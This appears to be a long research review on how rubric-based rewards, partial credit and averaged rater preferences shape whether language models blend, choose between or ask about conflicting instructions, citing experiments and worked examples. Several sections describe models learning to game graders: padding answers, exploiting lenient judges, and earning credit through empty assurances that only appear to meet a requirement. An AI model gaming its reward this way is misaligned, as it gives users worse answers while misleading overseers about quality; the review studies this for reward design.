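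These figures assume that the grader takes the user's answer into account. If it still applies both original criteria after she has said that length doesn't matter, the 1,500-word report scores 0.50, the same as it would have scored without the question. Any penalty for asking would then make asking score lower than choosing. Grading the whole conversation doesn't reward questions unless the criteria change with the answer.

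The case for asking is also weaker if the user can correct a draft. Suppose the model picks one instruction at random, and the user either accepts the report or asks for the other version, which then earns full marks. She needs a correction half the time. If each correction lowers the score by *k*, which includes the trouble of reading the wrong draft, acting first scores 1 − 0.5*k* on average. Asking scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the deduction for a question, so asking scores higher only if *c* is less than half of *k*. If *k* is 0.20, for example, *c* must be below 0.10.

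## Does partial credit teach models to blend?

Adding up scores on separate criteria can teach a model to pad its answers and neglect difficult requirements, but there is much less evidence that it teaches blending. In the experiment closest to the two-instruction case, the model sometimes learned to meet the easier constraint and ignore the harder one, which is a form of choosing.

### Why developers reward the share of constraints met

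Several methods for training models on requests with many requirements use the share of constraints met as the reward. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses it on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each, all of which a program can check. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it on requests with more than ten constraints, where programs check the countable ones and a language model judges qualities such as tone. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted share of criteria met as the common reward.

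The practical reason for averaging is that a model may meet every constraint so rarely that an all-or-nothing reward gives nearly all of its replies zero. An average gives the model something to learn from when a reply meets only some of the constraints. On the hardest of the four levels in *RECAST*'s test, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters met every constraint in only 4.5% of requests, even after fine-tuning on 30,000 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, did so in 13.5%. Further training on the average raised the Qwen model's rate to 7.0% on the hardest level, though its rate fell from 6.5% to 4.5% on the level below.

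Developers can use this reward without believing that a partly compliant reply is nearly as good as a fully compliant one. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, for example, reward the fraction of constraints met, even though they note that a reply that breaks a single constraint is often unusable.

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging can lead a model to neglect some constraints, because the reply with the higher average may do worse on a particular constraint. They instead keep the all-or-nothing reward and make success less rare by taking a failed reply, deleting the constraints it missed from the request, and training on it as a success at the shortened request. In the running example, a 200-word report would count as a success once the request asked only for 200 words. The 450-word blend meets neither instruction, so it would succeed only if both were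 removed. This method therefore wouldn't reward blending on the original request, but it also wouldn't show the model which instruction to keep.

Both constraint datasets try to exclude conflicts. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues drop any constraint that contradicts one already in the prompt, such as a second rule about capital letters. Guo and colleagues have a language model select constraints that suit each request, partly to avoid contradictory ones. So if this training makes models blend conflicting instructions, they must learn the habit mostly from compatible ones. Both methods also use yes-or-no checks, so a reply earns credit only for the constraints it fully meets.

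### Additive scoring and padded answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the closest causal test of additive scoring. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions for 300 steps, with yes-or-no marks and an additive reward. It repeated the training with three random seeds and evaluated the answers in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

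The first score, coverage, uses criteria specific to each question, much like the checklists used in training. The second, appropriateness, uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested the model during training, much of the drop came in the first 50 steps, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9.

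The average answer also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers attribute this to compensation, where a model makes up for missing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. With equal weights, a correct decision about urgency adds no more to the score than a reminder to drink fluids. A small model often lacks the clinical reasoning needed for the decision, but it can give the reminder with almost none.

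### Changing how the criteria combine

To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but changed how they calculated the reward. In one version, they sorted each checklist into two to five groups, and the judge credited a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

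They also tested their own remedy, ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause. This clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit no matter what else the answer contains.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
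| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, plus one criterion for directness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria with one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
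| ProRubric with graded marks | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Grouping raised appropriateness to 34.9 and the overall rating raised it to 36.7, both with slightly higher coverage than additive scoring. The worst grouped run scored 31.9 and the best additive run scored 28.4, so the improvement from grouping was larger than the variation between seeds. An 8-billion-parameter model also did better under the overall rating, scoring 47.6 compared with 29.5 under additive scoring. Because the criteria were identical, scoring each one separately and adding the scores must have caused part of the damage.

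Partial credit didn't cause all of the loss in appropriateness. Grouping recovered about a third of it, and ProRubric less than two-fifths. ProRubric still adds scores across groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and the model trained with it wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone is unlikely to explain the decline. However, these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight of duplicates gave an appropriateness score of 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back up to 49.3 but removed most of the gain in coverage.

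Another result shows that an additive checklist can discourage some padding if it gives enough weight to staying on point. The researchers added one criterion to each additive checklist, rewarding replies that answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. This raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The improvement is not surprising, because the new criterion carried a sixth to a third of the total weight and covered nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The earlier change of weights couldn't do this because the original checklists had no criterion against burying the main decision.

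A word limit could play a similar role in the ten-findings example. If the limit had enough weight, the 1,500-word report would score much lower, but so would the 450-word blend, which also breaks the limit.

### What each reward pays for

The same study's edit test on 300 clinical cases helps explain why these rewards had different effects. The table shows how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

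| Edit | Additive | All-or-nothing groups | One overall rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Partly meet a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

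Under additive scoring, naming one more item added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the recommendation, name an item and still score higher. All-or-nothing groups removed the reward for naming items, and ProRubric's failure clauses penalised the needless test. None of the rewards deducted much for deleting the recommendation, so the remedies may have worked mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

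Naming an item also earned more than three times as much as partly meeting a criterion. These medical rewards therefore gave the model a much stronger incentive to pad its answers than to meet criteria only partly. A padded report on the ten findings would explain all of them in full and then add more material, which is closer to choosing completeness than to compromising on length.

Partly meeting a criterion earned 3.3 points under ProRubric and 2.2 under additive scoring. The difference is small and may be noise, or a judge reading a paragraph may form a general impression and overlook some gaps. Either way, a remedy for padding doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter about half-met requirements.

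### Graded marks within a group

In its additive runs, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instructed the judge to pass a criterion only when the answer met all of its requirements. This officially ruled out the partial marks that a blend relies on. Appropriateness still fell by 28 points, so the drop didn't depend on graded credit.

The researchers tested graded credit in a version of ProRubric in which the judge marked each group of criteria from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it. Appropriateness was 36.3, compared with 36.8 for the pass-or-fail version, a difference well within the variation between seeds. They therefore don't claim that strict grouping is better than graded grouping. In both versions, the model can't collect points for one criterion in isolation. At least for this measure of quality, the fault in the additive reward was that a high score on one criterion could make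 up for a low score on another.

This finding weakens the general case against graded credit, but it is only weak evidence about blending. Each group contained related medical criteria that a good answer could usually meet together, and the study didn't count compromises. It also didn't test graded marks on criteria that are scored separately and then added up, where a leniently marked blend would gain the most.

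### Differences between domains

The same researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. They compared the domains using 200 prompts from each and four general criteria: whether the reply addresses the main request first, fits the user's context, avoids repetition and unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns below show how much each of two edits raised the additive reward before training.

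| Domain | Change in appropriateness, additive | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The loss was largest in medicine, where simply naming an item also earned the most credit. The science checklists required things like derivations, so naming a topic earned nothing, but the reward still favoured adding correct, unrequested material. Regrouping the original criteria restored only about 3 points in science, while ProRubric's rewritten groups restored 7.5, so the wording of the criteria seems to matter there as well as how they are combined.

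Writing is the domain most like the ten-findings report, and additive training improved the answers there. Two judge models compared the trained and untrained writers without seeing a checklist, and the untrained writer won at most 1.4% of the pairs with a clear winner. The researchers don't know why writing was different, but they suggest that the trained writer may have worked extra material into the text instead of appending it. The result is evidence against the idea that additive scoring spoils answers to ordinary writing requests, although the prompts weren't designed to contain conflicts.

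The science checklists also averaged 7.5 criteria per question, while those in the other domains averaged 27 to 32, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the checklist.

The results also depend on the judge. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of clear decisions, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the trained model's extra completeness than to its extra length. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model overall. But appropriateness fell by 28 points when DeepSeek was the judge, and by only 8 when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. The direction of the medical result is therefore more certain than its size.

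### Judges that pass half-met criteria

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 36% of undeserved passes were for half-met criteria. In nearly all of these cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a reply with only one. Replies with too few items made up only about 3% of all undeserved passes.

The two kinds of mistake reward different responses when instructions conflict. Suppose a rubric combines the word limit and the full explanations in a single criterion. A judge that accepts one of the two would pass both the 200-word report and the 1,500-word report, which would reward choosing. A judge that accepts too few items might pass a report that explains seven findings instead of ten, which is closer to rewarding a near miss. The 3% figure doesn't measure how often judges pass near misses in general, because it also depends on how many criteria asked for a set number of items.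 But it does show that most of the 36% isn't direct evidence for blending.

Training can make a model better at exploiting a lenient judge. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how many of the criteria newly passed by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. If a judge is lenient towards blended answers, training could teach a model to exploit that leniency in the same way.

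A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

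Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused this reversal by specifying what to include much more fully than what to avoid. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check accuracy or forbid something carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of accuracy and prohibition criteria it met fell slightly.

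*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the same criteria improved the answers, which supports the adding-up explanation, but adding one criterion for directness improved them almost as much, which supports the other. Mahmoud and colleagues provide only correlations on this point, and they ran each training setup once, so their results can't establish how much each factor contributes.

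A checklist for the ten-findings report could easily have the same imbalance, with ten items for the findings and one for the word limit. A reply that is too short may then fail ten items, compared with one for a reply that is too long. This would usually push the model towards the 1,500-word report. The checklist would favour the blend only if the judge also passed findings that the reply half explains.

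### Credit for empty assurances

Some judges give credit for content that the response doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "vacuous credit". In one of its examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to come in for follow-up and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to find out where the patient lives. The model only remarks that regional guidelines differ, without suggesting a schedule, but the judge still marks the criterion as met. Empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications can all earn credit this way.

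To measure how common the problem was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of those cases. The required content influenced the judges, but much less than it should have.

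These rates are high enough to show that a vague sentence can sometimes receive credit in place of the required content. They don't mean that 70% to 80% of all training credit is undeserved, because the test used only replies that had already received credit. An imperfect edit could also leave traces of the required content behind.

Vacuous credit rewards hedging more naturally than blending. A 200-word report could say that all ten findings are important and have implications for future work, without explaining most of them. If the judge gave it full marks for completeness half the time and none otherwise, it would average 0.75, more than the 0.70 a lenient judge gives the 450-word blend. The model would then do best by following the word limit and only appearing to follow the other instruction.

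### Partial credit on pairs of constraints

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared partial and all-or-nothing rewards for meeting pairs of constraints. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on ordinary prompts to which they had added two checkable constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same pair. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

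The results depended on what the model could already do. If it initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it initially met both at similar rates, both rewards usually worked. In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model quickly learned both constraints with partial credit but failed to learn under the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues conclude that neither reward is always better.

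When partial credit failed in this experiment, the model fully met one constraint and neglected the other. If two instructions conflicted, the same reward would give 0.5 for following either one and nothing for a blend that failed both checks. The experiment is therefore evidence that partial credit can encourage a model to choose one instruction, usually the one it already follows more easily. It used pairs of constraints that a single reply could satisfy, so it doesn't show what happens when no fully correct reply exists.

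### How a common blend could survive training

The theory in the same paper suggests how partial credit could preserve blending even when choosing scores higher. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed set of possible replies. In the simplest case, training pushes each reply with a strength equal to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. A common reply with a mediocre reward can therefore become more likely relative to a rare reply with a better one.

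In one simulation, the best reply had a reward of 1, a mediocre reply had 0.8 and all others had −1. The model first learned to give the mediocre reply almost every time and then got stuck there. When the researchers lowered the mediocre reply's reward to −1, the model moved straight towards the best one. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best reply is rare enough at the start.

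The ten-findings example could work the same way. Suppose that 70% of a model's replies are 450-word blends, 5% follow one instruction in full, and the remaining 25% score zero. A program enforces the word limit and the judge gives graded marks for completeness, so the blend scores 0.35 and choosing scores 0.50. The average reward is 0.27. If each kind of reply counts as a single possible reply, the initial pushes are:

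- Blending: 0.70 × (0.35 − 0.27) = 0.056
- Choosing: 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.27) = 0.0115

Training initially pushes the model towards blending almost five times as strongly as towards choosing, even though choosing scores higher. With strict yes-or-no marks, the blend would score 0, which is below the average, and training would make it less common. Partial credit could therefore help keep models blending even when the blend isn't the highest-scoring reply.

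This prediction comes from a simplified model. Real replies share wording and structure, so making one more likely also affects others. The prediction also holds only if blends are already common before this stage of training. In Lee and colleagues' tests of opposed personas, compromises were less common overall than replies in which one persona dominated, but they made up about half of the replies for the analyst and the explainer. Partial credit is most likely to preserve blending in conflicts of that kind, where a middle version is easy to write.

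### Applying the remedies to a conflict

The remedies for padding might not stop a model from blending. With all-or-nothing groups, the effect depends largely on whether the two conflicting instructions fall in the same group. If they do, a strict judge fails every reply on that group, so the group doesn't help the model learn which reply is better. If they fall in different groups, their scores still add up, and a judge that tends to pass near misses could still favour the blend.

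Randomly dropping checklist criteria has a similar limitation. Yang and colleagues found that a model's score from its training judge kept rising after its score from a stronger judge had peaked. To make the checklist harder to exploit, they dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half raised the stronger judge's late-training scores from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. But they also show that, before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropping criteria at random only rescales each reply's average advantage. So there is little reason to expect it to reverse a blend's average lead over choosing.

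Fan and Yoon's remedy scores each criterion by the lowest of three marks: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. The method also changed the checklists and added a separate reward for including the right facts, so the gain doesn't show how much using the lowest mark contributed. Using the lowest mark should reduce credit for empty assurances, but a blend that gets 0.7 on all three marks would still score 0.7.

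Failure clauses can target blending more directly, but someone has to decide what counts as a failure. A clause that fails any report over 200 words would settle the conflict in favour of the word limit, which may not be what the user wants. A clause that fails any report that breaks both instructions without telling the user would rule out silent blends, but the model could still choose one instruction or explain its compromise. It could also ask the user, but training could favour asking only if the checklist gave credit for it.

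## Does averaging raters' preferences favour the compromise?

A reward model trained on the pooled preferences of raters who disagree can score a blended answer above the answer that most of them prefer. Whether it does depends on which replies the raters compare and how developers combine the raters' labels. The theory is well established, but researchers have tested it mostly on simulated raters and have seldom checked whether a compromise scores highest.

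### How a reward model ranks replies when raters disagree

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other. If the first reply's score is higher by *d*, the formula is:

P(rater prefers the first reply) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities best fit the raters' recorded choices.

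If 60% of choices favour one reply, the formula can't distinguish two camps with firm opposite views from one group of raters who all waver. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

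The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. Raising a reply's score slightly makes the model predict that it will win more often. At the best fit, no small change of this kind brings an improvement, which requires that:

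average predicted win rate of a reply = average actual win rate of that reply

The right-hand side is the reply's Borda count. The left-hand side always rises with the reply's score, so a reply with a higher Borda count also has a higher score.

This proof assumes that training can give each reply any score, independently of the others. It also assumes enough comparisons to reveal the true percentages, pairs drawn from a single pool of replies, and a best fit with finite scores. Real reward models break the first assumption because one network scores every reply, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a simple reward model ranks one reply above another even though every rater prefers the other. The restriction can also work against blends. If a reward could only rise or fall steadily with word count, a 450-word report could never outscore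 both a 200-word and a 1,500-word one. Large networks are much more flexible, but the theorem is still only an approximation for them.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the Borda count also determines which replies become more likely under direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model.

### When the blend wins

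Suppose raters compare three replies to the request for a short but complete report on ten findings: the 200-word report (A), the 1,500-word report (B) and the 450-word blend (M). The 60% who care more about the word limit rank them A, M, B. The other 40% care more about completeness and rank them B, M, A.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other replies, so its Borda count is 0.60. The blend wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 60% of those with B, so its Borda count is 0.50. The reward model therefore gives the highest score to the majority's choice. The blend would average 0.50 however the raters split, so with only these three replies it can never score higher than the larger group's favourite.

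The result changes if the raters also see a badly written 450-word report (X), which both camps rank just below the good blend.

| Reply | Borda count without X | Borda count with X | Majority contests won, with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200-word report | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |
| M: 450-word blend | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B: 1,500-word report | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| X: poor 450-word report | – | 0.33 | 1 |

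Every rater prefers the blend, M, to X, which raises the blend's score to 0.67. A's score stays at 0.60 because the raters who want completeness prefer even a clumsy 450-word report to a 200-word one. The blend now has the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to it. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages puts the blend about 0.22 ahead of A. The model therefore predicts that 55% of raters prefer the blend to A, when only 40% do.

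Adding weak blends to the pool strengthens the effect. With *k* weak blends, the good blend wins whenever the larger camp's share is below (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). That limit is two-thirds with one weak blend and 80% with three.

Other additions to the pool don't help the blend in this way. Exact copies of the good blend leave it at 0.50, because raters split evenly between identical replies. Adding a terrible reply that both camps rank last raises A to 0.73 but the blend to only 0.67. If the pool contains a good and a weak version of each of the three replies, and raters care more about their preferred instruction than about the quality of the writing, A beats the blend by 0.68 to 0.60. In these examples, averaging favours the blend only when the raters see an unusually large number of weaker blends.

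Such pools could be common, since developers often collect comparisons between replies from the same model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies. If a model already tends to blend, raters may therefore be choosing mostly among blends.

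The Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies, and a blend isn't always the most acceptable one. Suppose both camps would be fairly happy with a reply that gives separate versions, first a summary and then the full report, and rank it just above the blend. That reply would then score 0.67 and the blend 0.33. A clarifying question could also come first if both camps ranked it second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how ignoring the strength of preferences can change the winner. In their example, 60% of raters value one reply at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A second reply is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the others, while a third is worth 2 to everyone. The first reply has by far the highest average value, at 6, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. Yet the second reply has a higher Borda count, 0.60 compared with 0.57, because it beats the third so reliably. (These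 figures count a comparison of a reply with itself as half a win.)

A higher score doesn't guarantee that the trained model will usually blend. In the idealised version of preference training that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each reply's original probability by an amount that grows with its score, and a setting controls how strongly the scores count. At a strength of 1, the blend's lead of 0.22 would raise its probability relative to A's by 24%. At a strength of 10, the same lead would multiply that ratio by almost nine. Even then, a model that almost never blended before training might still give A more often.

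### How developers combine the labels

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority label. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority. The last column of the table shows that A beats all three other replies and the blend beats only two, so majority labels restore A to first place, even with the poor blend in the pool. This remedy needs several raters for each pair, because if one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, there is no majority to take and the Borda result returns.

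Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce replies that do well in pairwise comparisons against any alternative, without giving each reply a single score. In the four-reply example, the ideal solution is always to write A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others.

Neither method removes a compromise that most raters want. Suppose 40% of raters rank the replies A, M, B, where M is the blend, another 40% rank them B, M, A, and the remaining 20% like M best and have no preference between A and B. The blend then beats each of the others by 60% to 40% and comes first under all of these rules. In this case the reward model's higher score for the blend reflects a real majority preference, even though only a fifth of the raters rank the blend first.

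### Simulated raters who want short, medium or long answers

Shirali and colleagues describe a summarisation task similar to the ten-findings request. A third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values of the long and short summaries. The last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. The researchers call this "mediocrity promotion".

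Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer the medium summary to each alternative only 50.3% of the time. Majority labels would still favour it in both comparisons if there were enough raters to detect such small margins. Without the third group, the 50.3% figure would fall to 39%.

Two camps alone can also favour the medium summary if both like it enough. Suppose the camps are the same size, and each values its own favourite at 4 and the other's at 0. If raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the medium summary wins most of its comparisons only if each camp values it above 2. This matches the half-marks threshold for a rubric with two equally weighted criteria.

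Shirali and colleagues also trained a small model on a toy problem with 40 replies arranged in a circle. Three equally large groups of simulated raters had favourite replies spaced ten steps apart. DPO learned to prefer replies near the middle favourite, although the replies that raters valued most on average were near the two outer favourites. This is the clearest demonstration that pooled preferences can push a model towards the middle. However, the middle reply was also one group's favourite, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when everybody ranks the compromise second.

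Their larger experiment used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and about 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, they randomly picked a simulated rater who wanted long, short or mid-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the raters' average values on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on verdicts that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. With DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Pooling the labels therefore lost some information, but the researchers didn't report which length the trained models favoured, so we can't tell whether pooling favoured mid-length replies.

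An earlier simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether reward learning penalises divisive options. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The average value rises steadily with the option's number, but the Borda count falls from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. A reward model can therefore score a safe option above one that half the raters value highly and the rest don't value at all, though none of these options was a compromise between the others.

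Survey data suggest that the choice of comparisons also matters outside toy problems. Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each answer. They then calculated Borda counts for different mixes of alternatives. Changing the mix could alter the ranking in 20% of questions and the top answer in 9%. In half of the questions where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the mix was enough to change it.

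One survey question asked how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count when all answers appeared equally often in the comparisons, even though each group ranked it only second or third. Shifting a fifth of the mix of answers being compared changed the winner. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, and for most questions the Borda count agreed with the average values. The data also came from people choosing survey answers, not from raters comparing a model's replies.

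In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups. One group wanted 20 to 35 words, another wanted a technical answer of 40 to 60 words, and the last wanted 60 to 90 words. A single reward model matched one group's preferences 56.2% of the time and the other two groups' preferences about 41% of the time. Using separate reward models for the different kinds of preference raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%.

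If the best-served group was the one that wanted mid-length answers, this would be weak evidence that pooling favours compromise. The paper doesn't identify which style that group preferred, and calls it the majority although all three groups had 20 raters. The single model's overall accuracy was also below the 50% expected from guessing between two replies, so it may have learned very little. The result is therefore better evidence of the harm from pooling incompatible preferences than of which reply pooling favours.

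### Real reward models and disputed pairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested mixed objectives on a dataset from Anthropic, whose labels record either which chatbot reply is more helpful or which is less harmful. At first, their reward models could infer the objective from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness data used prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. To hide this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective.

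They then compared reward models on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on harmlessness preferred it in 3.7%. The model trained on both objectives preferred it in 25.1%, roughly midway between the two.

The combined model had only a safe reply and a harmful one to compare, so its midway percentage means it favoured one objective in some cases and the other in the rest, not that it preferred midway replies. A language model trained on such a reward might learn to choose differently from prompt to prompt without blending the two objectives.

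The paper's method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree. In one version of the method, differences between replies accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in scores when the data had a single objective, but only 53% when the objectives were mixed. The method could therefore detect hidden disagreement without information about which objective each label reflected.

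The researchers also used these ranges to make the reward more cautious, by ranking replies according to nearly their worst plausible score. In another version of the method, this cut the preference for harmful replies from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. When instructions conflict, however, the same caution could encourage blending, because a blend that both groups tolerate has a better worst-case score than a 200-word report that delights one group and annoys the other. Developers who want fewer blends might instead use a wide range to identify disputed requests and train the model to ask about them.

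*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements between human raters in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters gave conflicting verdicts on 39% of the response pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. Whether trained on majority labels or on every rater's label, the models scored the two responses in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which raters agreed.

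The researchers also measured whether a small difference in scores could identify a disputed pair. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The researchers' own models, which predicted a range of scores for each reply, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. Jiang and colleagues, using 25 raters per example, found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on replies that divided the raters.

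Averaging doesn't fully explain why reward models give decisive scores to pairs that raters disagree about. Each prompt in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 has only two replies, so a reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it. If the raters split evenly, an unrestricted reward model trained on all their labels would give both replies the same score. The actual models may instead have relied on patterns from other prompts, such as a general preference for more detail. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on decisive scores for disputed pairs can produce a language model that serves only one point of view, which would be closer to choosing than to blending.

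In the four-reply example, the blend wins because the same raters also compare it with a worse blend. A dataset with only two replies per request lacks that extra comparison, so the reward model has to learn the value of compromise from other requests. Some developers do ask raters to rank several replies and then split the ranking into pairs, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

### Whether raters disagree about which instruction matters

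Averaging can cause blending only if raters disagree about which of the conflicting instructions to follow. None of these experiments collected human ratings of requests with conflicting instructions. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who labelled the causes of disagreement in a sample of disputed pairs, often finding more than one. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one case, raters disagreed over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of disputes.

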